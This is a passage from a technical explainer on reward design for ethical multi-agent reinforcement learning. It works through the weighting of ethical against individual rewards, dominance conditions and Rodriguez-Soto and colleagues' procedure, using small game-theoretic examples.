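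Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues give every agent the same weight, because they consider it unfair to reward some agents more than others for the same good behaviour. They note that different weights would work too.

In the table above, the weight w has to make the efficient, helpful policy better than every unethical one. The efficient, helpful policy earns 7 + 3w, and the policy that breaks one rule comes closest to it with 10 + 2w, so any w above 3 is large enough for that agent. If the selfish policy earned 12,000, w would have to be about 2,400. Under the definitions, ethics comes first however much reward is at stake, but the weight needed to achieve this grows with what the agents can gain by misbehaving.

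Game A is a two-agent example of the problem. Suppose the designer sets a normative reward of −1 for defecting and no evaluative reward. Cooperating is then the only ethical policy for each agent, and mutual cooperation is the best-ethical equilibrium. When the normative reward is added with weight w, defecting earns 5 − w against a cooperator and 1 − w against a defector, while cooperating earns 3 and 0. Cooperating is dominant if w is at least 2.

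At exactly w = 2, however, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 whether it cooperates or defects. If agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates, neither gains by switching, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, although agent 2 gets nothing. The weight still solves the design problem, which requires only one good dominant equilibrium. In this respect, the requirement is looser than the 2021 standard for a single agent. A designer who wants to rule out ties must choose a weight slightly above the threshold, such as 2.1 in Game A.

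### Reasons for the smallest weight

Any weight above the threshold gives agents the same best policy, so in theory the designer could choose a huge one. The researchers instead look for the smallest weight that works, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues give three reasons for this in *Automated Ethical Design*.

One argument for a small ethical weight is that ethical rewards may cost something to provide when agents are deployed, and a larger weight makes them more expensive. This is a good argument if a platform pays its participants, but a weak one if the reward is only a number in a simulator. It also applies mainly to the evaluative reward. In Game A, agents who always cooperate never incur the penalty, so a weight of 100 would cost the designer no more than a weight of 2.1.

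Another reason to choose the smallest weight comes from AI safety, where a common principle is that designers should limit the impact of their interventions. The smallest weight changes the original rewards as little as possible. Its size depends on the scale of the designer's initial ethical reward, since doubling that reward halves the weight and leaves the new game unchanged.

The remaining reason is stable training. Very large rewards can destabilise deep reinforcement learning, for example through exploding gradients, where neural network updates become so large that learning breaks down. Agents may then ignore their individual goals. In a gathering game, all five agents earned more individual reward after training with a weight of 2.6 than with a weight of 10. One agent's individual return rose from −165 to −138, while its ethical return was about the same (15.3 and 16.0). This is one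 comparison in one game, but it fits the claim that imperfect learning causes the loss of individual reward at the higher weight, because a perfect learner would find the same best policy at both weights.

A designer who is unsure of the agents' preferences still has reason to choose a larger weight, because the smallest one that works leaves little margin for error. If w is 2.1 in Game A and an agent values exploiting a cooperator at 5.5 instead of 5, it earns 3.4 by defecting against a cooperator and 3 by cooperating, so it defects.

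### Several values in order of rank

So far the ethical reward has represented a single moral value, such as beneficence. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, a 2023 workshop paper, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the approach to several ranked values for a single agent. Each value has its own reward, positive for praiseworthy actions and negative for blameworthy ones. The agent's individual goal counts as one more value, called achievement, which can have any rank except the highest. Some moral values may therefore rank below the agent's own goal, which the two-reward model does not allow.

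In this model, an ethical policy scores as high as possible on the top-ranked value, with ties decided by the next value, and so on. The researchers' example has one state, four actions and three values, with value 3 ranked first, value 1 second and value 2 third. The last three columns show weighted totals. The first two use the researchers' weights, and the third uses equal weights, added here for comparison.

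| Action | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Weights 10, 1, 100 | Weights 3, 1, 4 | Weights 1, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 5 | 4 | −1 | −46 | 15 | 8 |
| a₂ | 1 | −2 | 8 | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| a₃ | 4 | 3 | 8 | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| a₄ | 5 | 3 | 2 | 253 | 26 | 10 |

Actions a₂ and a₃ tie on value 3, and a₃ is better on value 1, so a₃ is the ethical choice. Both sets of weights the researchers give put all four actions in their ranked order. The design problem only requires the ethical action to rank first, and equal weights are enough for that here. As in the two-reward model, the researchers look for small weights because they assume that incentives cost the designer something.

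They prove that suitable weights exist in every finite environment with one agent. With two values, the designer gives the higher-ranked one enough weight to outweigh any possible gain on the other. She can then treat the weighted pair as a single value, add the next one, and repeat. Unlike the 2021 result, the proof does not assume that one policy can satisfy all the ethical goals, because the ranking settles any conflict. For example, if honesty ranked above generosity, an agent would not steal the apple to give it away. Within each value, however, rewards and penalties are again combined into one number, so an agent can offset a wrong with a good deed of the same kind.

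The computation required grows exponentially with the number of values, but the researchers' algorithm handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in less than five hours.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) is a journal article that develops this work with a driving example involving safety, achievement and comfort. The vehicle learns different behaviour depending on how the designer ranks the three values. The method still covers only one agent, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues (2025) listed the case of several values and several agents as future work. If the designer kept dominance as the target, each agent would need a policy that was best under the ranking whatever the others did, and each added value would add another way this condition could fail.

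## Checking that a suitable weight exists

The designer needs a weight that makes ethical behaviour each agent's best choice whatever the others do, but some games have no such weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that one exists if every agent has a policy that is dominant when ethical reward comes first and individual reward second. This condition is a property of the original game, so the designer can check it before computing a weight.

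### Dominance with ethics ranked first

Whether a policy is ethical or best-ethical depends on what the other agents are doing, so the best-ethical policy can change when they change. Two stronger definitions remove that dependence:

- An ethically-dominant policy has the highest possible normative value and the highest possible evaluative value, from every state and whatever policies the others follow.
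- A best-ethically-dominant policy is ethically-dominant and, whatever the others do, earns at least as much individual reward as any other policy that is ethical against them.

If every agent has a best-ethically-dominant policy, those policies together form a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. The equilibrium is strict if each agent's policy earns more individual reward than any other ethical policy.

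In Game A with a penalty of −1 for defecting, cooperating is the only ethical policy whatever the other agent does. Mutual cooperation is therefore a strictly best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, even though defecting still earns more individual reward.

Penalties for an agent's own actions often allow such a policy, because an agent can usually refrain from an act whatever the others do. Rewards for good deeds are harder to handle, because an agent's policy can respond to what the others have already done, which the state shows, but not to what they are about to do. In Cleanup, for example, the best place to start cleaning may depend on where the other agents will clean next.

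### Why a large enough weight works

The main result, Theorem 1, is that if a game has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, then some weight w > 0 makes it a dominant equilibrium of the weighted game. Two propositions lead up to it:

- Proposition 1: if the game has an ethically-dominant equilibrium, there is a weight at which every dominant policy of the weighted game is ethically-dominant.
- Proposition 2: if the game has a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, there is a weight at which every dominant policy of the weighted game is best-ethically-dominant.

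The idea behind the theorem is easiest to see by comparing two policies directly. Fix an agent, a state and the policies of the others. Let π* be the agent's best-ethically-dominant policy, and consider any alternative. Switching from π* to the alternative has two effects:

- L is the ethical value the agent loses, with the normative and evaluative parts added together.
- G is the individual value the agent gains.

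In the weighted game, π* is at least as good as the alternative exactly when w × L ≥ G.

L is never negative, because π* is ethically-dominant. If L = 0, the alternative matches π* on both the normative and the evaluative part, since it cannot beat π* on either. The alternative is therefore as ethical as π* from that state on, and π* earns at least as much individual reward as any such policy, so G is at most 0 and the inequality holds at any weight. If L is positive, the inequality holds for any w ≥ G/L.

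In the earlier table of five policies, G/L is 1 for the most selfish policy, 3 for the one that breaks one rule and helps others, and 2/3 for the one that keeps the rules and helps nobody. The threshold is the largest of these ratios, 3.

That table held the other agents' policies fixed. For π* to be dominant, w must be at least G/L for every alternative, every state and every combination of the others' policies. If there are finitely many combinations, the ratios have a maximum, and any weight at or above it works.

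The published proof is different. It starts with a dominant policy of the weighted game that is not ethically-dominant, and raises the weight until that policy stops being dominant. Doing this for every such policy proves Proposition 1. But it does not show that an ethically-dominant policy is dominant in the weighted game, which might have no dominant policy. Proposition 2 has the same form, and Theorem 1 requires the converse of Proposition 2. The 2022 workshop version by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues includes the converse and justifies it in one sentence that amounts to the argument above.

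### Opponents that randomise

The argument works only if there is a largest ratio. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ensure there is one by considering only deterministic policies, which pick a single action in each state. A game with finitely many states and actions has finitely many such policies. To justify this restriction, the researchers cite the indifference principle from game theory, under which a mixture of actions is a best response only if every action in the mixture is.

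Checking only deterministic policies is enough for the agent's own alternatives, because some deterministic policy is always among its best responses. This argument does not cover the opponents, who may randomise for reasons of their own. In a one-shot game, however, L and G against a randomising opponent are averages of their values against each of its actions, so a weight that works against every action also works against any mixture. The opponent's probabilities weight the payoffs without changing them, a fact that *Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (2024) also uses in its analysis of one-shot games. Markov games need separate treatment, because an opponent can randomise again each time play returns to the same state.

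Suppose agent 1 runs a repair stall and agent 2 is its only customer. In each round, agent 2 either brings something to be repaired or leaves for good, and agent 1 decides at the same time whether to work for free or charge one point. If agent 2 brings something, agent 1 repairs it in the next step and earns an ethical reward of 1, plus the point if it charged. The game ends if agent 2 paid, because it never returns, but after a free repair it is back at the stall one step later. Agent 2's own rewards are always zero.

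Let q be the probability that agent 2 brings something in any round, and let γ = 0.8. Each free repair brings play back to the stall after two steps, which discounts the future by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64:

| Agent 1's policy | Ethical value | Individual value |
|---|---|---|
| Always free | 0.8q / (1 − 0.64q) | 0 |
| Always charge | 0.8q | 0.8q |

Working for free always earns at least as much ethical reward as charging. The two tie only when the customer never comes, and then neither earns any individual reward either. So working for free is best-ethically-dominant. In the weighted game, however, it beats charging only if

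w ≥ (1 − 0.64q) / (0.64q)

The threshold is about 0.56 for a customer who always comes, about 15 for one who comes 10% of the time, and about 155 for one who comes 1% of the time. No weight is large enough for every customer. A designer who considered only deterministic customers, who always or never come, would settle on 0.56. Because agent 2 is indifferent between its actions, every weight also leaves a Nash equilibrium in which the customer comes very rarely and agent 1 charges.

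Theorem 1 therefore holds for opponents with deterministic policies, but not for all opponents that randomise. This matters little in practice, because an agent gains little by charging a customer who rarely comes. With w = 10, charging beats working for free by at most about 0.03. More generally, in a finite game with a best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, a large enough weight makes the agents' gains from deviating as small as the designer likes.

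If the equilibrium is strict, some weight works against every randomising opponent. An alternative that almost ties with π* on ethical reward then earns less individual reward, so near-ties can't raise the threshold without limit. For example, suppose agent 1 also earns an individual reward of 0.05 whenever it chooses to work for free. A weight of about 5.25 then covers every customer, whereas a calculation using only deterministic customers gives about 0.46. The designer should therefore include randomising opponents in her calculation even in strict games.

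### Opponents that react and opponents that learn

Opponents can also respond to what an agent has done. Suppose the agents play Game A repeatedly with γ = 0.8 and a penalty of −1 for defecting, and the state records agent 1's first move. Agent 2 cooperates in the first round. In every later round, it cooperates if agent 1 began by defecting and defects if agent 1 began by cooperating.

Against this perverse opponent, an agent that always cooperates earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If it defects once and then cooperates, it earns 5 − w + 2.4 + 1.92 + … = 17 − w. Constant cooperation is therefore at least as good only if the weight w is at least 14, compared with 2 in the one-shot game. Theorem 1 still holds here, and a weight of 14 is enough against every opponent whose policy depends on this state.

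The theorem does not cover an opponent that remembers earlier moves that the state does not record. A designer who computed a weight of 2.1 for Game A would have no guarantee against agents with such memory, such as those that use recurrent neural networks.

Agents that are still learning have to find their dominant policy from data collected at different times, while the other agents may also be changing. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) explains that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen, and wrong when every agent is changing at once. In Game A with w = 2.1, for example, an agent might have tried cooperating mostly when the other agent was defecting, and defecting mostly when the other agent was cooperating. It would then value cooperation at about 0 and defection at about 2.9, and so prefer to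 defect even though cooperating is strictly dominant. Continued exploration should correct the mistake, but the theorem does not establish how long that takes.

### A game that no weight can fix

Two agents come to a river that has a path on each bank, and they choose left or right at the same time. A child is in the water, and it takes two people on the same bank to reach the child. If the agents chose the same side, then in the next step each can earn an ethical reward of 1 for helping. If they chose different sides, there is nothing they can do. There are no individual rewards or penalties. With γ = 0.8, the weighted values of the initial choice, assuming that agents help when they can, are:

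| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes left | 0.8w, 0.8w | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 goes right | 0, 0 | 0.8w, 0.8w |

Agent 1 can earn the ethical reward only by going the same way as agent 2. So neither agent has an ethically-dominant policy, and Theorem 1 does not apply. No weight w gives the game a dominant equilibrium either, because w only scales the table and doesn't change which side is better.

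The game still has two good Nash equilibria, one in which both agents go left and help, and one in which both go right and help. It also has a third equilibrium, in which each agent tosses a coin to choose a side. An agent does equally well on either side when the other tosses a coin, so both agents' policies count as ethical under the definitions, although the child drowns half the time. Agents that each behave ethically given the others' policies can therefore still produce a poor outcome for the group.

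Letting the agents move in turn does not restore dominance. The second agent can follow the first, but the first agent's best choice still depends on how the second will respond. A convention works better. If the designer adds an ethical reward of 1 for going left, even an agent that expects the other to go right gets 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right, so left is better whatever the other does. The drawback is that the designer is calling an action praiseworthy only because it helps the agents coordinate.

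A best-ethically-dominant equilibrium is sufficient but not necessary for a suitable weight to exist, as a variation of the game shows. Suppose the left path is more pleasant and gives an individual reward of 1, with no ethical reward for choosing it. If agent 2 goes right, agent 1 gets 1 by going left and 0.8w by going right. As long as w is below 1.25, going left is dominant, and both agents go left and help. This equilibrium is good and dominant even though no policy is ethically-dominant. If the weight rises above 1.25, going left is no longer dominant, because meeting the other agent then matters more than the pleasant path. Raising the weight until it works is therefore safe only in games that satisfy the theorem's condition.

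### Three different guarantees

A designer might mean any of three things when she says that her environment leads to ethical behaviour:

- Some Nash equilibrium of the weighted game is ethical.
- Every Nash equilibrium of the weighted game is ethical.
- Ethical behaviour is dominant for every agent.

Games A and B, with a penalty of −1 for defecting, show how these come apart as the weight rises. The table lists the equilibria in which neither agent randomises:

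| Weight | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | One agent cooperates, the other defects | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| 2 | Both cooperate, or one cooperates and the other defects | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| 2.1 | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

At a weight of 1.5, Game B has an ethical equilibrium, but cooperation is not dominant. At a weight of 2, cooperation is dominant in both games, yet each still has an equilibrium in which someone defects. Making cooperation dominant therefore does not ensure that every equilibrium is ethical.

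The reverse does not hold either. Suppose agent 1 has the payoffs of Game B, agent 2 gets 4, 3, 1 and 0 for the same outcomes, and w = 1.5. Cooperating is then strictly dominant for agent 2, and agent 1's best response to cooperation is to cooperate, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. But cooperation is not dominant for agent 1, which would get 0.5 by defecting against a defector and 0 by cooperating with one.

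Theorem 1 of the 2023 paper gives the third guarantee and, since every dominant equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, the first as well. It does not give the second, which matters because, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out, Markov games typically have several equilibria, and the rewards to each agent and to the group can differ greatly between them.

The workshop paper aimed for the second guarantee. Its version of Theorem 1 adds that every Nash equilibrium is best-ethically-dominant at any weight slightly above the one that makes the good equilibrium dominant. The argument is that an agent behaving unethically in some equilibrium could switch to π*, which earns more ethical reward and is at least as good overall. Even a small increase in the weight makes switching strictly better, so the old joint policy is no longer an equilibrium. If π* is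 also dominant against randomising opponents, this shows that the remaining equilibria are best-ethical, but not that they are best-ethically-dominant. For example, if the customer at the repair stall never comes, charging is a best-ethical response but not a dominant policy.

If each agent has a strictly dominant policy in the weighted game, those policies form the only Nash equilibrium, because in any other joint policy some agent would gain by switching. For this to hold, the designer needs a strictly best-ethically-dominant equilibrium in the original game and a weight above the threshold. Raising the weight alone is not enough, because two equally ethical policies with the same individual reward will tie at every weight.

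Ties are riskier for some learners than for others. Garrido-Merchán notes that an equilibrium relying on a weakly dominated action, one that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, can fail once agents occasionally make random moves. In Game A with w = 2, suppose agent 2 intends to cooperate but defects by accident 1% of the time. Agent 1 then gets 2.97 by cooperating and 2.96 by defecting. Exploration therefore favours cooperation, but by a margin of only 0.01, which a learner could easily miss. Setting w = 2.1 widens the margin to about 0.11.

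A game can have a unique equilibrium even if its agents have no dominant policies. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when the designer of a two-player zero-sum game can change the rewards to make a chosen joint policy the only equilibrium. It also gives an efficient algorithm for doing so with close to the smallest possible change. That designer can adjust the reward function freely, but an ethical designer who has already fixed her ethical rewards can only adjust the weight.

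### What a designer can check

The easiest check is to look for a counterexample. The designer picks a few contrasting policies for the other agents, such as always helping, never helping and acting at random. For each one, she finds agent i's best-ethical policies by maximising ethical reward first and individual reward second, which is an ordinary single-agent problem. If no single policy is best-ethical in every case, the game has no best-ethically-dominant equilibrium. In the river game, testing against one opponent that always goes left and one that always goes right is enough to show this. If one policy is best-ethical in every case, that is evidence but not proof, since the policy might fail against an opponent she hasn't tried.

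A stricter check can prove dominance at a given weight. For each state, the designer computes two numbers in the weighted game:

- the worst return the target policy can get, if the other agents do everything they can to hurt it
- the best return agent i can get by departing from the target policy in that state, if the other agents do everything they can to help

If the first number is at least as large as the second in every state, the target policy is dominant, even against opponents that randomise or remember earlier moves. In both calculations a single planner controls the other agents, so standard single-agent methods apply. Garrido-Merchán describes this worst-case reasoning as the link between game theory and robust control, where an engineer plans for the most harmful disturbance.

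Passing this check proves that a suitable weight exists, but the check is conservative because it compares the target policy's worst case with the alternative's best case. In one-shot Game A, it requires a weight of 5 instead of 2, and in the repeated version above, 17 instead of 14. It can also fail at every weight even when the game has a dominant ethical policy, for example if the agent can take a harmless detour that loses no ethical reward.

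No general test covers the cases between these two checks. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues leave such a test to future work and call it challenging because testing whether a Markov game has dominant equilibria is still an open problem. Comparing every policy is infeasible even in small games. With seven actions in each state, a single agent in the apple game has 7 to the power of 18,432 deterministic policies. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues instead argued informally that each agent's best-ethical policy in that game does not depend on the other agent.

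One-shot games are much easier to check. Garrido-Merchán notes that a linear program for each action, a standard optimisation problem that can be solved quickly, can determine whether that action is strictly dominated. As of 2026, Markov games still seem to lack an equivalent. The closest recent work is *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which monitors agents as they play. It tests whether agents are in equilibrium in repeated one-shot games, but treats verifying this directly in Markov games as intractable. For those, it instead tests whether the agents are following a specified joint policy or have moved to an alternative. A designer with a target policy could use such a test to notice when agents abandon it, but not to determine whether the policy was dominant.

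## Computing the target behaviour and the weight

Theorem 1 shows that a suitable weight exists but not how large it is. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues therefore give a two-stage procedure. The designer first computes the joint policy she wants the agents to learn, and then a weight that makes each agent's part of it that agent's best choice. Both stages split a game with n agents into n single-agent problems by fixing what everyone else does. The procedure assumes that the game has a strictly best-ethically-dominant equilibrium, written π*. The steps are:

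1. Choose any joint policy for the agents.
2. For each agent, assume that the others follow that policy, and find the agent's best policy with ethical reward ranked first and individual reward used to break ties.
3. Join the n results. The joint policy is the target, π*.
4. For each agent i, assume that the others follow their parts of π*.
5. Find the smallest weight wᵢ at which agent i's part of π* earns it the most total reward.
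6. Set the ethical weight w to the largest of w₁, …, wₙ.

The largest weight that any agent needs works for all of them because, as long as the others follow π*, a weight that is enough for an agent is still enough when the designer raises it. In the donation-box game, one agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the other 1.6, so the designer would use 2.6.

The designer can't set the agents' policies to π*, so she uses it only as a reference for computing the weight. To compute π*, she has to know how the game's states change and what each agent's individual reward is.

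### Why any starting policy will do

For step 2, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a lexicographic form of value iteration. Ordinary value iteration repeatedly updates the estimated value of each state from the estimates for the states that can follow it, until the estimates converge. The lexicographic form tracks an ethical value and an individual value for each state, and uses the individual value only to choose between actions that tie on ethical value. It takes no more computation than the ordinary form.

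In a game that meets the assumption, the choice in step 1 doesn't matter because each agent has only one best-ethical policy, and it is the same whatever the others do. In Game A, cooperating is each agent's only ethical action, so joining their policies always gives mutual cooperation.

If the game doesn't meet the assumption, the procedure can return a target that isn't ethical. In the river game, two agents can help a child only if they choose the same bank. Suppose the designer starts from a joint policy in which agent 1 goes right and agent 2 goes left. Agent 1's best policy against an agent that goes left is to go left, and agent 2's best policy against an agent that goes right is to go right. Joining these two policies sends the agents to opposite banks, where neither can help. A designer can often catch this by running the first three steps from several different starting policies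 and comparing the targets.

### One agent's weight

While the other agents follow π*, each of agent i's policies has an individual value and an ethical value, which the designer can plot as a point on a graph. For a given weight w, the agent's best policy is the one with the highest sum of individual value and w times ethical value. The policies that are best at some positive weight form a trade-off curve called the partial convex hull. As the weight rises, the best policy moves along this curve towards higher ethical value, and the smallest sufficient weight is the weight at which it moves to the ethical end.

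*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* gives an example in which garbage blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 at its destination and loses 1 for every step spent elsewhere. It loses 10 in normative reward if it throws the garbage at another agent, and earns 10 in evaluative reward if it pushes the garbage into a bin. Three policies lie on the curve, with these discounted values at the start of the game:

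| Policy | Individual value | Normative value | Evaluative value | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent, ignores the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Puts the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 or more |

At exactly 0.7, the last two policies both total 2.27. The agent might learn either, so the researchers add a small margin and use 0.71.

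Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the designer has to compare only two points, the ethical end of the curve and its neighbour on the curve. In this game the neighbour is the policy that ignores the bin, so the weight is (2.27 − 0.59) / 2.4 = 0.7. Suppose there were also a clumsy policy with an individual value of 0.6 and an ethical value of 2.3. It would be the second most ethical policy, but comparing it with the ethical one would give a weight of 0.1, which is far too low. It doesn't count as the neighbour because it isn't the best policy at any weight and so isn't on the curve.

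The shortcut paper compares the policies only in states where an episode can start, while the other paper requires the ethical policy to be better in every state. The stricter requirement is safer with several agents, because another agent's mistake can take the game into a state that π* never reaches, where misbehaving may earn more reward.

Most of the computing time goes into the curves. Computing a curve with m policies takes on the order of m log m times as long as value iteration, and the designer must do it once for each agent. She can save some time by computing only the part of the curve she needs, with the individual weight fixed at 1. Finding the weight from the curve then takes only sorting and simple comparisons. In the donation-box game, the whole calculation took an hour on a 12-core machine, compared with 24 hours to train the agents. But value iteration goes through every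 state, and the number of states grows quickly with the number of agents, so larger games need an approximate procedure.

### From Nash equilibrium to dominance

Step 5 considers only what agent i does when the others follow π*. The weight is therefore the smallest that makes π* a Nash equilibrium of the designed game. The design problem requires π* to be a dominant equilibrium, which is a stronger condition.

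Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues close the gap by assuming Condition 1, which requires that, at any weight w, π* is a Nash equilibrium of the weighted game if and only if it is a dominant equilibrium. The demanding part is the implication from Nash to dominant. Theorem 2 then states that, under Condition 1, any weight that makes π* a Nash equilibrium also makes it dominant.

The proof of Theorem 2 takes one line, because the theorem restates Condition 1. So whether the procedure gives dominance depends on whether the game satisfies that condition, and none of the six steps checks this. If the condition fails, Theorem 1 still guarantees that some weight works, but the procedure may return one that is too small.

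The ratio G/L compares the individual value an agent gains by departing from its target policy with the ethical value it loses. Dominance needs a weight that covers this ratio whatever the other agents do, but the procedure computes the ratio only for the case where they follow π*. Condition 1 holds if the ratio is no larger when the others behave differently, which means that keeping an agent ethical takes the largest weight when the others are already ethical.

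### Games A and B

The two prisoner's dilemmas, added here as illustrations, show how the condition can hold or fail. Neither they nor the rule below comes from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. Suppose the designer gives an ethical reward of 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. The target in both games is mutual cooperation.

This shifts an agent's choice by w, as the earlier penalty of 1 for defecting did. The weight an agent needs against each opponent therefore equals its original gain from defecting.

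| | Weight needed against a cooperator | Weight needed against a defector | Procedure's answer | Weight needed for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Game B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The procedure considers only the case where the other agent cooperates, because the target is for both agents to cooperate. In Game A, this gives a weight of 2, which also makes cooperation a best response to a defector. In Game B, it gives a weight of 1. At any weight between 1 and 2 in Game B, mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, but so is mutual defection.

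Learning agents could easily end up in the bad equilibrium, as in the earlier change to Game B. If the designer adds a margin to the procedure's answer and sets w = 1.1, cooperating with an agent that acts at random earns 2.6 on average, while defecting earns 3. Two agents that start by acting at random would therefore both at first learn to defect, even though the designer followed every step correctly.

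The general rule uses greed (T − R) and fear (P − S). With an ethical reward of 1 for cooperating, the calculation goes as follows:

- Mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium if R + w ≥ T, which means w ≥ greed.
- Cooperating is dominant if also S + w ≥ P, which means w ≥ greed and w ≥ fear.
- The two requirements are the same at every positive weight exactly when greed is at least as large as fear.

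This holds for any two-agent, one-shot social dilemma with symmetric payoffs. Chicken passes easily because its fear is negative. Stag Hunt is the worst case because an agent already prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium without any ethical reward. The procedure would accept any positive weight, even one so small that it leaves the game almost unchanged. With the payoffs given earlier, cooperation needs a weight of 1 to be dominant.

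With more than two agents, the designer can read the weight off a Schelling diagram. When k of the others cooperate, the weight an agent needs is D(k) − C(k), the gap between the defectors' curve and the cooperators' curve. The procedure uses the gap at the right-hand end of the diagram, where all the others cooperate. Condition 1 holds if the gap isn't wider anywhere else. In a game that lasts many steps, the diagram is only a rough guide, since each curve averages over the policies the researchers sampled.

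### When a few agents are enough

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues expect Condition 1 to hold in games where some, but not necessarily all, agents have to act to meet the shared ethical goal. Their example is the child in the shallow pond, where one rescuer is enough. They write that in such games an agent needs the largest weight when the rest already behave ethically, but they don't prove it.

The reason is probably free-riding. Suppose four agents are at the pond, and each decides at the same time whether to go to the child. Going costs an agent 3 in individual reward and earns an ethical reward of 1. If enough agents go, the child survives, and each agent gets an individual reward of 2 whether or not it helped. The table gives the weight an agent needs for going to be as good as walking on:

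| Rescuers needed | No others go | One other goes | Two others go | Three others go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Four | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

An agent whose help makes the difference needs a weight of only 1, because it gets 2 back when the child survives. An agent whose help makes no difference needs 3, so dominance requires 3 in every row. The procedure takes the weight from the last column, which is also 3 if one or two rescuers are enough. If all four are needed, the last column is 1, because each agent's help makes the difference when the other three go. The procedure would then return 1, and at that weight an agent that doubted any of the others would not help.

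So the expectation holds for simple games of this kind, but not in general. Suppose one rescuer is enough, but rescuers leave a coat worth 4 on the bank, and the other three agents steal it instead of going in. An agent now needs a weight of 3 − 2 + 4 = 5 to go in. The procedure still returns 3, because nobody steals coats in the target behaviour.

The condition is least likely to hold in games about restraint, such as Harvest. Suppose one apple is left in a patch, taking it earns an agent 1 in individual reward, and the designer sets a penalty of 1 for taking it. If the others leave the apple alone, the patch regrows and is worth 0.6 to the agent, so a weight of 0.4 is enough to make it hold back. If a rival will take the apple anyway, holding back is worth nothing, and the agent needs a weight of 1. The procedure returns 0.4, which doesn't stop an agent from racing a greedy rival to the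 apple. In Cleanup, by contrast, an agent gains most from skipping the cleaning when others keep the river clean and the apples grow.

The condition is harder to meet when opponents can react. In the repeated version of Game A, where the state records agent 1's first move, the procedure returns a weight of 2, because the target has agent 2 cooperating in every round. But a weight of 14 was necessary against the perverse opponent that rewards an early defection. Condition 1 therefore fails, even though greed is larger than fear in each round. Few agents would behave this way, so a designer might reasonably ignore the failure, but her weight would then work only against plausible opponents and would not make the target a dominant equilibrium.

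A designer who doubts the condition can repeat steps 4 to 6 while the other agents follow bad policies, such as always defecting or acting at random, and keep the largest weight she finds. In Game B, one extra run against a defector raises the weight from 1 to 2. In longer games she can't try every policy, so this gives only a lower bound on the weight that dominance requires.

### Rescaling the ethical reward

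The designer has to choose numbers for the ethical reward before she can compute a weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that the scale of these numbers doesn't affect the target. She can multiply the normative part by one positive number and the evaluative part by another, and use different numbers for different agents. If Condition 1 holds both before and after the change, any best-ethically-dominant equilibrium of the original game is dominant in both of the designed games.

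Such rescaling leaves the ethical policies unchanged, so the first stage returns the same target and the second stage adjusts the weight to the new scale. In the garbage example, suppose the designer makes the penalty for hitting the other agent a hundred times smaller, so that the normative value of throwing the garbage is −0.1 instead of −10. Throwing the garbage then becomes the main alternative to using the bin, and the weight rises from 0.7 to about 1.63, but the target is still to use the bin.

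The target stays the same, but the incentives can become uneven. Suppose the ethical reward for cooperating in Game A is 1 for agent 1 but 0.1 for agent 2. Agent 1 needs a weight of 2 and agent 2 needs a weight of 20, so the procedure returns 20, and agent 1 receives ten times the incentive it needs. This also breaks the rule that the designer must treat all agents equally.

A designer who rescales the two parts differently also has to check Condition 1 again, because the change can make it fail. Suppose each of two agents can help, idle or steal, with an ethical reward of 1 for helping and a penalty of 1 for stealing. If the other agent helps, an agent gains 1 in individual reward by idling instead of helping, and 4 by stealing. If the other agent doesn't help, idling and stealing each gain it 2. Idling gives up 1 in ethical reward and stealing gives up 2, so the agent needs a weight of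 2 in either case, and the condition holds. If the designer halves the reward for helping, idling gives up only 0.5 and stealing gives up 1.5. The agent then needs a weight of about 2.7 if the other agent helps and 4 if it doesn't, and the procedure returns the lower number.

Theorem 3 also allows the designer to add a constant to each part, but this is almost useless. In a game with both penalties and praise, adding a constant would break the rules that the normative reward is never positive, that the evaluative reward is never negative, and that no action can earn both. If she ignored those rules, adding a reward at every step would make no difference in a game that never ends, because every policy would collect it equally. In a game that stops when an agent reaches its goal, it would reward the agent for delaying.

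The theorem does not cover changes within one part. Suppose an agent must either lie or steal. If the penalty is 1 for lying and 2 for stealing, the target behaviour is to lie. If the designer raises the penalty for lying to 3, the target behaviour is to steal. She must therefore decide how lying compares with stealing, though she can leave open how a gift compares with a theft.

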